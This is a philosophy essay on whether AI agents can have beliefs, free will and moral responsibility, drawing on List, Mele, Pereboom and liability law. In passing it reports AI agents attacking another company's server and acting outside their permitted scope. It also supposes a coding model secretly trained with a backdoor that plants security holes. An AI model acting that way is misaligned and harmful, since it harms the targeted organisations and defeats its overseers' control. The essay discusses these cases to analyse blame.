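Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, think such arguments rest on a philosophical mistake. A system trained for one purpose may have to keep track of the truth to achieve it. Someone travelling from Prague to Toronto only wants to get there, but she needs accurate beliefs about flights to do so. Likewise, a model with something like a map of the world might predict the next word of a travel guide better than one that had learned only which words tend to occur together. Goldstein and Levinstein also deny that memorised text and shallow shortcuts fully explain what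 the models do.

None of this proves that models have beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann say that whether they do is "largely an empirical matter". In 2023 they tested two methods of reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity, and both failed to generalise in very basic ways.

### What experiments have found since

Models often give different answers to the same question, depending on who asks and what came before. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-5's stated beliefs changed a great deal after debates and attempts at persuasion, while Claude Sonnet 4's were more likely to drift as it read and did research. People also change their minds after debates and reading, so these changes do not rule out belief. It is more troubling that the models' statements and behavior often did not change together, because when a model states a new opinion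 but acts as before, it is hard to tell which opinion it holds.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measured how well a model's beliefs hold up alongside everything else the model accepts or leaves open. A model may be as confident that Oslo is in Norway as that Paris is in France. But if it also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden, its belief about Oslo is more fragile. They define the stability of a belief *P* as

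$$\gamma(P)=\frac{\text{number of statements } x \text{ for which } \Pr(P\mid x)>t}{\text{number of statements } x}$$

Here *x* stands for each of the other statements in the test that the model does not disbelieve, and Pr(*P* | *x*) is the probability the model gives to *P* when it takes *x* as given. The threshold *t* is the lowest probability the model gives to any statement that counts as one of its beliefs. If *x* stands for 100 statements in turn, and the probability of the belief about Oslo stays above the threshold for 88 of them, the belief's stability is 0.88. To estimate the probabilities, Dies and colleagues used a probe, a small program trained to read a model's internal activity.

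Dies and colleagues tested 12 models on three subjects. Typical stability was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for the definitions of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. The strength of a belief on its own explained less than half of the variation. When the researchers challenged the models in conversation, less stable beliefs shifted more than equally strong but more stable ones in 83% of the combinations of model and subject. It is not obvious that a system that repeated text without having beliefs would show this pattern. But different models tended to be unstable on the same statements, and the researchers accept that this could come from the statements themselves or from the way they measured stability.

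Evidence about goals is similarly mixed. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a small OpenAI model navigate walled grids one step at a time. They trained a probe to reconstruct the model's own map of the grid from its internal activity. The map had only roughly 70% of the squares right, but it usually placed the goal close to its true position.

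On average, 58% of the model's moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map. Many of these mistakes therefore look like sensible steps by an agent that misjudged where things were. Some of the matches must be luck, since there are only four directions to move in. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than they fitted the map, perhaps because the researchers had to reduce a blurry location to a single square.

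When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial. Without the door, it still picked up the useless key 17% of the time. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key about two-thirds of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned from games to associate keys with progress. The model pursued the goal it was given, but this association may sometimes have distracted it.

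The most direct test would compare what a model says with what it believes, which requires models whose beliefs researchers already know. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models whose hidden beliefs contradicted what they said, and confirmed those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. Detectors based on internal activity or word probabilities did much worse on these models than on models told to lie. An AI judge that read the reasoning did better, partly because Cooney had chosen beliefs that were visible in it. Cooney concludes that no current lie detector can support confident claims about what a model believes.

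These experiments give some reason to take intentional agency in AI seriously. But they cannot show that a particular agent knew it was breaking into a real company rather than a test server, which is the kind of fact needed before blaming it.

### Agents without a brain

Philosophers already discuss organised groups as agents that are neither people nor animals. List and Philip Pettit have argued that a well-organised group, such as a company, can have beliefs and goals of its own. Economists routinely explain what a firm does by assuming that it wants profit. Sometimes the members' own opinions cannot explain what the group does. For example, a board of three directors who vote separately on each point can release a model that each of them considers unfit, and the company then acts as if the model were ready.

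List cites the philosopher Kendy Hess, who argues that a company is not just a puppet of the people who run it, but can act from its own reasons and so act freely. Whether the law should treat it as a person is a separate question. Comparing AI systems to companies shows that an intentional agent need not be a living thing, but it is less helpful for deciding who is to blame. A company acts through people who could have refused, so there is usually a person to question as well as the company, whereas an AI agent may act without anyone having had the chance to refuse.

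### Three conditions for free will

List defines free will by three conditions. They are meant to fit the distinctions that judges draw, for example between a planned crime and harm done by a sleepwalker:

1. **Intentional agency:** the agent can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
2. **Alternative possibilities:** there are different things it could do.
3. **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to how it acts.

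Some philosophers, including Dennett in some of his work, argue that free will does not require being able to do otherwise. Their standard example is Martin Luther, who is supposed to have said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to take back his criticism of the Church. They argue that he surely acted freely. List replies that Luther could have recanted but was not prepared to betray his values. Being predictable does not make someone unfree either. List's friends know that he dislikes alcohol and always orders something else in restaurants, but he could still order wine.

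He also argues that anyone who explains behaviour by beliefs and goals assumes there were alternatives. A political scientist who asks why people voted for one party assumes that they could have voted for another. Similarly, an engineer might ask why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping. If the best answer refers to how the car evaluated its options, that answer assumes the car had options.

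For causal control, a mental state has to be a "difference-making cause" of the act, which requires two counterfactual statements to be true:

- If the person had not been in that state, they would not have acted as they did.
- If they had been in that state in other, similar circumstances, they would have acted in the same way.

Suppose a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. Without that intention she would have kept her arm down, and with it she would have raised her arm even from another chair. Her exact brain state was not necessary in this way, because she would still have raised her arm if one neuron had fired a moment later. So her intention explains the vote better than a complete description of her neurons would, even though the intention depends on them.

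Researchers can try to test such claims on an AI model by changing its internal states. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of their model's activity with activity from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they did this in every layer of the network at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where their probe had read the map had no effect. So the map may not guide the moves, or the model may store the same information in several places. However, an earlier study they cite found that the internal representation of the board in a model trained on the board game Othello did influence its moves.

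### How a deterministic machine could have options

A system is deterministic if its exact state at any moment allows only one future. Compatibilists think that people could have free will even if the universe were deterministic, and incompatibilists disagree. In a survey of professional philosophers that List cites, almost 60% called themselves compatibilists. For humans the dispute is partly hypothetical, because physicists have not settled whether nature is deterministic. It is more pressing for computers, which engineers build so that the same program with the same input gives the same result. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, but the random numbers normally come from a deterministic program.

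Compatibilists who don't think free will requires the ability to do otherwise can accept that a deterministic AI system might have it. In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Morgan Porter (2024) relies on Dennett's idea that free will is the ability to respond to reasons. Porter gave language models moral dilemmas with the randomness switched off, and argues that they showed a form of free will because they adjusted their judgements when new considerations came up, such as a personal relationship. But some of these considerations were social pressures, and a model that gives in to pressure may be unstable rather than responsive to reasons.

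List has a harder task, because he wants to keep both determinism and real alternatives. List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, starts from the fact that many exact physical states can amount to the same state of an agent, described by its beliefs, goals and surroundings. Suppose an AI agent has found a way into another company's server and is considering whether to use it. Its computer could be in either of two exact states, M1 or M2:

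| Exact state now | State of the agent now | Only possible next exact state | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Wants the data, knows a way in, suspects it is off limits | N1 | Goes in |
| M2 | Wants the data, knows a way in, suspects it is off limits | N2 | Stops and reports the flaw |

A system is deterministic if any two of its possible histories that match up to some moment also match from then on. The computer's exact histories meet this definition because N1 must follow M1 and N2 must follow M2. The agent's histories do not, because its beliefs, goals and surroundings are the same in both rows and leave open both going in and stopping.

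The natural objection is that both options seem open only because the description of the agent leaves out detail. The computer is in either M1 or M2, and anyone who knew which could say what it was bound to do. Similarly, if someone tosses a coin and covers it after it lands, onlookers can't tell whether it is heads or tails, but the result is already settled.

List (2023), in *Agential possibilities*, replies that the finer, physical description is not the only correct one. A system can be deterministic at the physical level and indeterministic at the level of agency. Beliefs and goals are part of the best explanations of behaviour, not just an imprecise description of particles, and those explanations determine what counts as possible for an agent. When people say that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, they mean that he had the ability to do so, regardless of how the atoms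 around him were arranged. List accepts that he would be wrong if psychologists found a theory on which people's beliefs, desires and circumstances always left them only one possible action.

This reply shows that the two descriptions are consistent, but it may not give the agent a choice worth having. M1 and M2 might differ only in the seed of the computer's random-number generator, in which case the agent would go in or stop because of a number unrelated to its reasons. List answers a similar worry about "fluke" choices by distinguishing what an agent can do from what it endorses or has reason to do. Luther could have recanted, but only refusing fitted his values. This answer works less well for an agent whose goals support both options.

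Several philosophers deny that List has reconciled free will with determinism. Galeazzi and Rendsvig, in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, find his model logically consistent but think it falls short as a defence of compatibilism. Gebharter, in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, uses List's own commitments to build a probabilistic model in which physical determinism rules out alternatives for the agent. *Compatibilist libertarianism* gives an example, the "atomic slit case", in which physical detail bears on what an agent can do. If this example is sound, List cannot ignore such detail when he asks what was possible.

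The philosopher Helen Steward goes further than most incompatibilists and argues that determinism would rule out agency as well as free will. In her view, to act is to settle something that was not settled before, and in a deterministic world everything is settled from the start. A computer whose every step follows from the last would seem to settle nothing. Adding a truly random device, such as one triggered by radioactive decay, would remove the determinism without giving the machine more control. *Free will as structured unpredictability* tries to avoid this problem by requiring choices that are unpredictable but still meaningful. List rejects unpredictability as a condition of free will.

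Free-will sceptics such as Derk Pereboom and Robert Sapolsky think that nobody has free will, because everything people do results from physical processes they do not control. Christian List answers that courts and the social sciences could hardly operate without assuming that people make choices. If the sceptics are right, an AI system has no less free will than its developer, and anyone who wants to blame only the developer needs a reason other than free will.

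### A Minecraft player and an imaginary drone

The philosopher Frank Martela argued in 2025 that some AI agents already meet all three of List's conditions. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes his two examples. Voyager is a real agent that uses a language model to play the video game Minecraft. It sets itself tasks, writes programs to carry them out and saves the programs that work. Spitenik is an imagined killer drone with the abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. Martela argues that people have to assume such agents have free will to understand and predict them, and he thinks the same is true of current language-model agents in general.

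Voyager is better evidence than Spitenik, because Spitenik has whatever abilities its inventor gives it. The design stance still explains much of what Voyager does. Its engineers wrote the prompts used to get a new task from the language model and the code that saves useful programs, but they did not decide which task the model would propose. Martela's argument therefore depends on whether beliefs and goals inside the model explain its proposals.

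Martela says these agents have "functional" free will, as opposed to "physical" free will. List would drop the distinction because it makes the functional kind sound second-rate when, in his view, free will exists only at the level of agency. He is also more cautious than Martela, offering a way to find out whether an AI system has free will without claiming that any current system does.

Aalto University goes further than Martela in linking free will to blame, suggesting that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the agent. In an interview, ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, Martela compared AI with a dog that attacks a child. People blame the dog and try to train it, but the owner is still responsible. Similarly, he said that the developer of a drone "still carries the main responsibility". The comparison assigns the machine less moral responsibility than it seems to,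 because people blame a dog mostly to change its behaviour, and few hold it morally accountable.

### Whether the test is too easy

List's test for free will may seem too easy if a video-game player can pass it, especially since it does not require consciousness. List thinks that a being could in principle choose and control its acts without experiencing anything. He leaves experience out because free will, as he understands it, can be described from the outside, while consciousness concerns what things are like for the one who has it. Those who believe that a choice requires someone who experiences making it will take this as proof that the test has missed something.

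Another worry is that a system might count as having free will only because nobody understands it. List allows free will to be attributed to an AI system so complex that explaining it without reference to beliefs and goals is practically infeasible. A developer could then seemingly give its product free will by making it harder to understand, and researchers could remove that free will by working out how the product operates. List can partly answer this worry. Complexity alone is not enough, since attributing goals to the weather does not improve predictions of it, and he holds that mental states do not disappear when people learn how they arise. But then it shouldn't matter whether another explanation is feasible, and List needs to say how much better than the alternatives an explanation in terms of beliefs and goals has to be.

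In 2004, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued that an artificial system can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. Free will, in their view, would require special internal states "enjoyed only by human and perhaps super-human beings". Their approach would let people correct or switch off a harmful system without first deciding whether it had a mind. List thinks their view is closer to his than it appears, because they also say that such agents could have acted differently if they had chosen differently.

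Floridi later described systems like ChatGPT as agents without intelligence. In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, van Lier doubts that they are agents in the sense that matters to philosophers, which requires some things to be "up to" the agent. Floridi and Sanders's approach is useful for deciding what to do with a dangerous machine, but calling a machine a moral agent does not close a responsibility gap if the machine cannot be responsible.

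An AI system that passed List's test for free will might still not be morally responsible. List argues that moral responsibility requires both free will and the capacity for moral thought. He defines free will without mentioning morality, and he thinks that great apes probably have it. A chimpanzee that bites its keeper may have been able to do otherwise, but it cannot ask itself whether biting is wrong. The OpenAI agent that called the others' conduct "clearly unethical" used moral language, but it is uncertain whether it understood those words.

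## Whether a designed agent can deserve blame

An AI system could have free will and understand right and wrong, yet still not deserve blame if somebody else gave it the values it acts on. People often excuse victims of brainwashing for this reason, and training a model to pursue some goals and avoid others may be similar to brainwashing.

### Values that somebody else chose

Most arguments against blaming machines name an ability that machines lack, such as consciousness, and claim that blame requires it. Engineers can reply that they will build that ability into the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä (2016), in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, avoid this reply by supposing that the engineers have already succeeded. Their imaginary robot is conscious, has emotions and can examine its own values. They argue that it would still not be responsible:

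1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, which requires that the values it acts on are authentically its own.
2. A value is not authentically an agent's own if something else instilled it and the agent cannot get rid of it.
3. A robot's makers instil its basic values, and it cannot get rid of them.
4. So a robot is not responsible for acts that stem from those values.

The second premise comes from the philosopher Alfred Mele. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who happily works 12 hours a day. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but prefers a more varied life, and has thought hard about why. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly replace Beth's values with Ann's. Beth now loves working long hours and, on reflection, approves of her new life. The two women's minds now work alike in every way that seems to matter, so if Ann governs herself and Beth does not, the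 difference must lie in how they got their values. Mele thinks an agent that never had any other values could also fail to govern itself, such as one a devil created with its desires already fixed.

Hakli and Mäkelä don't think it would help if the robot could learn. A robot that learns by trial and error needs a goal before it starts, such as maximising a reward, or it would have no reason to do anything. Its makers supply that goal. They contrast the robot with a boy whose tyrannical father, a soldier, raises him to share the father's values. The son becomes a mercenary, but after a few years of killing he begins to question his life, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. Hakli and Mäkelä wonder whether anyone could even imagine a robot doing this. Popa similarly argues in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that AI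 systems can pursue goals by themselves but still depend on the goals and values that people build into them.

The third premise is doubtful for language models. The reward in their training is a score, and training doesn't necessarily make a model want high scores. If a model comes to want anything, it may want something its makers neither chose nor know about.

The second premise has a bigger problem. Most parents did not choose to love their children and cannot stop. But if a father bribes an official to get his son into a good school, the biological origin of his love does not excuse him. Hakli and Mäkelä can't reply that an engineer is an agent and biology is not, because they say the source of such a value need not be an agent. They say the kind of process that shaped the agent matters instead, so they need to explain why engineering is a worse kind than biology and upbringing.

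### Diana's plan and Professor Plum

Mele later described a case in which nobody's values change. A goddess called Diana knows everything about a deterministic universe. She wants an event to happen in 30 years, so she assembles a zygote (a fertilised egg) in a woman called Mary, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who brings the event about. Ernie is sane, self-controlled and good at thinking things through. In a passage quoted in *The Zygote Argument remixed* (Fischer, 2011), Mele adds that if Ernie has any values he cannot get rid of, they play no part in the act. Hakli and Mäkelä's second premise therefore does not excuse him, but many people feel he is not to blame, because Diana planned what he would do before he was born.

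Mele's zygote argument starts from that feeling. Because of the way Diana made him, Ernie is not responsible for anything. But in a deterministic universe, there is no significant difference between the way his zygote came to exist and the way any other did, so nobody in such a universe is responsible for anything. Mele does not endorse this conclusion, because he is undecided about whether Ernie is responsible.

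Derk Pereboom, the free-will sceptic, reaches the conclusion more gradually. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons, although he can generally respond to moral reasons. The cases differ in how he comes to reason so selfishly:

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts thinking about what to do.
2. Neuroscientists program him at the beginning of his life.
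3. The community he grows up in instils the same selfishness in him.
4. He grows up normally in a deterministic world, and nobody manipulates him.

Pereboom argues that Plum is not responsible in the first case, and that no two neighbouring cases differ in a way that could make him responsible in one but not the other. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either. A trained model seems to fall between the second and third cases. Its developer shapes it from the start, as the neuroscientists shape Plum, but does so through practice and grades, which are more like an upbringing.

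If Pereboom is right, the argument that excuses the machine also excuses the engineers who built it, at least if the world is deterministic. Galen Strawson's argument does not depend on determinism. People act as they do because of the way they are, so to be ultimately responsible for an act, a person must be responsible for the way she is. That would require her to have chosen to be that way, but she would have made that choice because of the way she already was. The same problem arises for her earlier character, and so on without end. Strawson concludes that nobody is ultimately responsible for anything, in the sense of being its first source.

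Robert Kane also thinks free will requires ultimate responsibility, but he believes people can have it. By his definition, a person is ultimately responsible for an act only if she is responsible for anything that was a sufficient cause or motive for it. A habitual liar may be unable to tell the truth today and still be ultimately responsible for lying, if his own earlier choices made him a liar. For Kane, the regress ends at choices that were not settled by anything before them. His example is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees someone being attacked in an alley. She is trying both to make herself stop and to make herself go on, so whichever she does, she succeeds at something she was trying to do. Critics answer that if nothing about her settles which effort succeeds, the result looks like luck.

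A deterministic program could not make the kind of choice Kane describes, and picking words at random would not be enough either. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that random variation in a model's output does not amount to choice or authorship. Kane would presumably agree, unless the system had really been trying to do both things the random draw decided between.

McKenna, in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, objects that the demand for a first source only restates the belief that responsibility and determinism are incompatible. The demand needs its own argument, and McKenna thinks the best one available comes from cases like Plum's. If that argument succeeds, nobody can claim that the makers, rather than the machine, are the first source of the machine's acts. People could still be responsible in the last-party sense.

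### Whether the designed agent is responsible after all

McKenna replies by going through Pereboom's cases in reverse. *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) explains that McKenna starts with the fourth case, where an open-minded person has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible. If neighbouring cases don't differ in any relevant way, that person should keep an equally open mind about the first. Some new parents and religious converts change profoundly without foreseeing or controlling it, and McKenna thinks such people make it easier to believe that a manipulated agent could be responsible.

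Fischer makes a similar argument about Ernie. Suppose John and Mary conceive him by accident, despite using contraception. The accident has no bearing on whether he is responsible for something he does 30 years later. Nor would it matter if they had wanted a baby, or even if they had chosen the moment because they believed it would make him do it. So, Fischer argues, Diana's intentions make no difference either. He admits that someone who starts with Diana can reason in the opposite direction, and calls the result a stalemate. A stalemate is still a problem for Hakli and Mäkelä, whose argument depends on design counting against responsibility.

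Harry Frankfurt went further, holding that a manipulator can give a person a whole new character and that the person is then responsible for acting on it. This is hard to accept in another of Mele's cases, where psychologists implant a killer's values in a kind woman called Sally while she sleeps. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, sees no good reason not to, and kills him that afternoon.

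A middle position is that manipulated people are responsible but less to blame. Montminy and Tinney defend this view of Plum because he would find it unusually hard to do the right thing. The same question arises in the real case of Robert Alton Harris, who murdered two boys with astonishing callousness after a life that had consisted almost entirely of abuse, cruelty and detention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism*, the philosopher Gary Watson did not claim that this history had left Harris unable to act responsibly, but thought that learning about it makes people less sure how to blame him.

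Other philosophers accept that Ernie is not responsible and look for a difference between him and everyone else. Robyn Repko Waller argues that the difference is Diana's intention. On her account, a person deserves less blame for an act if another agent intended that act and intervened to bring it about, unless the person arranged the intervention. Parents rarely intend particular acts that their children will perform as adults, so most people remain fully responsible.

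Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, objects that Diana could manipulate someone without intending to. Suppose she knows that implanting the zygote will also change Mary's values and cause her to do something 20 years later, but does not care. Diana has still manipulated Mary. Gudmunsen therefore holds that a person is not responsible for an act if its "causal source" is another agent's action. The causal source is the cause with the strongest and most reliable connection to the act.

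On this view, natural forces never excuse anyone. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who changes overnight just as Sally did, but because of an electromagnetic storm. The view implies that Natalie is to blame and Sally is excused, which seems unfair, since neither did anything to bring the change about. Gudmunsen accepts this kind of result and compares the storm to the luck of being born in one country rather than another.

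Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, thinks the argument fails whether or not Diana's manipulation is what excuses Ernie. If it is, he differs from ordinary people, whom nobody manipulated. If it is not, the story about Diana is unnecessary, and equally convincing cases without a manipulator should exist. Natalie may be such a case, though she too has lost her earlier values.

In *Designing responsible agents* (2025), Gudmunsen argues that designed agents can be responsible on every mainstream theory of responsibility, although some theories set conditions that are harder for developers to meet. If Frankfurt is right that an agent's origins don't affect its responsibility, a developer only has to give it the right abilities. If an agent must be the source of its own acts, the developer also has to leave it enough independence. Gudmunsen had earlier doubted that ordinary machine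 learning leaves agents enough independence, and suggested letting artificial agents evolve instead.

### Whether training is like Diana's design

Diana chose one act and knew it would happen, whereas a developer chooses tasks and a grading rule and usually cannot predict what the model will do next week. Nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face, so on Waller's account OpenAI's training does not reduce whatever blame the agents might otherwise deserve.

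Gudmunsen's earlier account is less clear about this case. Gudmunsen argues that designers are the causal source of nearly everything today's AI systems do, because the systems would behave differently if the designers had wanted something else. This shows that training strongly affects what a model is generally like, but its effect on a particular act may be much weaker. One OpenAI agent went ahead with the attack on Hugging Face, while another refused to take part. If both ran on the same model, they had the same training, so that training cannot have reliably produced either decision.

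Some training is much more like Diana's plan. Suppose a developer secretly trains a coding model to leave a security hole whenever it works for a certain bank. The developer has chosen the act in advance and made it close to certain, so the model is hardly more than a tool for the crime. Most training falls between these extremes. For example, rewarding a model for never giving up makes it more likely to break rules, without determining which rules it breaks or when.

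Later changes to a model resemble different cases. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and retrains it to attack hospitals does to it roughly what the dean did to Beth. Someone who alters its internal activity in the middle of a task is like the neuroscientists who press a button to manipulate Plum. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) argues that Plum does not act intentionally in the button case, which would explain why excusing him seems natural. Neither comparison is a reason to excuse a model that acts on the values it had at release.

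Such a model has no earlier life in which it could have formed its own values. Mele's *Moral Responsibility* (2025) discusses imaginary agents who come into existence fully developed, with no past actions. These cases raise the question of whether a responsible agent must have the right kind of history or only lack the wrong kind. On the first view, a new model cannot be responsible for its first act, however capable it is. On the second, the question is whether training counts as manipulation, and it probably does not for acts that nobody chose in advance.

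### Who may do the blaming

Even if Ernie deserves blame, it would be outrageous for Diana to blame him. In *Manipulation and Moral Standing*, the philosopher Patrick Todd asks why manipulators seem unable to blame the people they manipulate. A compatibilist has to say that the victim is blameworthy but the manipulator lacks the moral standing to blame him, much as a father who taught his son to shoplift is in no position to scold him for it. Todd argues that this explanation fails, and that the better one is that the victim is not blameworthy at all.

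De Marco and Cyr report an objection by the philosopher Matt King. If the victim of manipulation were simply blameless, it would be wrong for anyone to blame him, but it seems worse when the manipulator does it. The manipulator's own involvement has to be part of the explanation, so our reaction to the manipulator's blame does not show that the victim is innocent.

Whatever a model deserves, the company that trained it may lack the standing to blame it. If the training rewarded cheating, the company is badly placed to express outrage when the model cheats. It may still report what the model did, and it has a duty to correct the model. Hugging Face did not train the agents, so it would be entitled to resent them if they deserved resentment.

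### What blame needs besides free will

List holds that responsibility requires the capacity for moral thought as well as free will. List adds that trying to build ethical AI can be seen as trying to build moral agents, so some systems may eventually become candidates for responsibility.

Gudmunsen suggests comparing how well agents respond to moral reasons by range, meaning how many kinds of moral reason they respond to, and by precision. A ruler who weighs each citizen's interests separately is more precise than one who considers only the general good. A moral agent must do about as well as the average person on both. Today's leading models can discuss a very wide range of moral reasons in detail, but philosophers disagree about whether the models understand them. Keshet thinks they don't, because a model does not stand behind what it says as a person stands behind a commitment, and because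 statistical patterns learned from data fully describe how it works. The second argument is weaker than it looks, since a complete description of a person's neurons would not show that she has no reasons.

Bad behaviour does not settle the dispute either. An agent that notes it is outside its permitted scope and carries on may not understand why that matters, or it may be like a person who knows that something is wrong and does it anyway, whom we would ordinarily blame. To tell which, researchers would have to find out whether the model's moral statements affect what it does.

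Some philosophers think understanding morality requires feelings. Carissa Véliz argued in *Moral Zombies* (2021) that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they are not sentient, meaning they feel nothing. In her view, understanding what it means to hurt someone requires knowing what pain is like, and to a system that feels nothing, values are only items on a list with numbers attached. Her argument is plausible for a being that has never felt anything, but it is less clear how much feeling is necessary. A surgeon born unable to feel physical pain could still know that she must not operate without an anaesthetic, though she would have experienced other kinds of suffering.

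Gudmunsen replies that consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency, because people competently judge which beings are moral agents without knowing which are conscious. But people can be good at recognising something without knowing what it consists of, just as they could tell water from oil before anyone knew about molecules. Søvik (2022), in *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*, describes the wider dispute as between those who require particular inner states and those who think the right behaviour and reactions are enough. There is no agreed test for whether a language model feels anything, and its reports are poor evidence because it learned to talk about feelings from people.

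Robert Sparrow, who argued against autonomous weapons, thinks the capacity to suffer matters because holding someone responsible requires that punishing them at least makes sense, and it makes no sense to punish something that cannot suffer. People do blame dead dictators, whom nobody can punish, but this is a weak objection because a dictator was the kind of being one could punish, and a machine that feels nothing never was. A stronger objection is that blame and punishment are different things. A woman who decides that her late husband treated her badly may not wish that anyone had made him suffer. If a machine understood what it had done, people might reasonably blame it too, even if deleting it would be no punishment.

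P. F. Strawson connected blame with personal relationships. People resent an injury when it shows ill will or indifference towards them, and they expect the other person to explain, apologise or make amends. They instead take what he called an objective attitude towards someone they see mainly as a problem to manage, treat or train. Developers nearly always take this attitude towards their models. When a model misbehaves, they look for the cause and retrain it.

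*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) describes an argument, based partly on Strawson, that language models cannot be authors because authorship requires accountability. Chatbots do apologise, but an apology commits the speaker to behaving differently, and a model that keeps no memory of a conversation cannot carry that commitment into the next one. Developers can give a model lasting memory, so this obstacle may be temporary. The remaining dispute is whether a system that remembered and kept its promise would have any goodwill towards the person it had wronged.

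### How people blame machines

Ordinary people are more willing than most philosophers to blame machines. In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (Kahn et al., 2012), 40 students each played a game with a robot called Robovie, which wrongly judged that the student had failed to win a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. On average, they held it more accountable than they would a vending machine and less accountable than a person.

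How people compare the responsibility of AI systems and humans depends on what kind of responsibility researchers ask about. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) describes two experiments on bail decisions, each with 200 people. Participants blamed AI systems and humans to a similar extent for the same decisions, but they assigned humans more of the kinds of responsibility that concern present and future duties.

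Blaming a machine does not always protect the people involved. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) reports a study in which participants judged crashes where a person and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both did, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have, which favors the car's maker over the driver.

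*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) examined how people blame companies and AI systems. Participants blamed an AI system more when they had imagined it as humanlike, with a name, an age, a height and a hobby. They gave the company a smaller share when they had to divide the blame among the parties, but the company's blame did not fall when they rated each party separately. Dividing the blame forces a trade-off because the shares have to add up to the whole. A juror or journalist who asks "whose fault was it, the company's or the machine's?" may create the same trade-off without noticing.

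### Whether blame is a fixed sum

Suppose two clerks each forge one of the two signatures needed to empty a client's account. Each knows the other will do it, and either could prevent the theft by refusing. Neither can say he is only half to blame because there were two of them. If the police later discover that the bank required a third signature, which a third clerk forged, the first two do not become less guilty.

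Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure of blameworthiness gives the same answer. If neither clerk would have lost anything by refusing, each has a score of 1, the same as a single clerk who forged both signatures. Their scores add up to 2, although there was only one theft. Friedenberg and Halpern's method for groups gives the pair a score of 1 and each clerk a half. The half scores are useful for comparing members of a group, but they do not mean that the client should resent each clerk only half as much as she would resent a lone thief.

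One clerk's conduct can still affect how much blame the other deserves. If the first held a gun to the second's head, the second deserves much less blame because he had no reasonable way to refuse, not because the first deserves more. His blame would be just as low if nobody had threatened him and he had forged the signature during a psychotic episode.

The same mistake may affect how people judge Ernie. De Marco and Cyr report the suggestion that people blame Diana and then wrongly infer that Ernie is innocent. One way to test this is to suppose that Diana is insane and therefore blameless, or to leave out the manipulator, as in Natalie's case. Anyone who still excuses the person who did the killing has some other reason for doing so.

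Blaming an AI agent should reduce the blame on its developer only if the facts that make the agent blameworthy also show that the developer had less control or less reason to expect the harm. For example, if a well-tested agent did something nobody could have foreseen, the developer may have an excuse, but the developer would have that excuse even if the agent deserved no blame.

In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä argue that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either. A company could not halve its blame by treating such a machine as a partner, just as a clerk could not halve his by attributing the second signature to his pen. If the machine is a moral agent, the company is in the position of one of the two clerks. OpenAI's decision to run the July test without its usual monitoring, despite earlier warnings, was equally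 careless whether or not the agents deserve blame for what they did next.

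## Civil liability without free will

A civil court can decide who pays for a harm without deciding whether a machine deserves blame for it. Suppose a garden centre's AI-steered delivery robot knocks down a pedestrian and breaks her hip. To recover her lost wages and the cost of her treatment, she could try four main kinds of claim, none of which depends on whether the robot meant to hit her or could have done otherwise.

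### Four kinds of claim

Under fault liability, she must prove that carelessness by the garden centre or the robot's maker caused her injury. For example, the garden centre might have ignored complaints that the robot kept driving onto the pavement. Courts don't examine even a human defendant's state of mind very closely. In the English case of *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man's badly built haystack caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had used his own best judgement, but the court measured him against a person of ordinary prudence, and he lost.

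If a garden centre's driver hits someone, the victim can use vicarious liability to make the garden centre pay, by proving that the driver was an employee, was careless and was doing his job at the time. A robot is not an employee and cannot commit a legal wrong, so if a robot hits someone, this claim works only if a human employee was careless, such as a technician who skipped a repair. A business that replaces its drivers with robots may therefore owe less to the people it injures.

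In a product liability claim against the maker, she must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury. The defect could be a cracked sensor in one robot, a design that leaves every robot of that model unable to see people in dark clothes, or a missing warning. The maker is strictly liable for the cracked sensor, so it pays even if its quality control was excellent. Lawyers also call liability for a bad design strict, but many American courts require proof that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is close to proving that the maker was careless.

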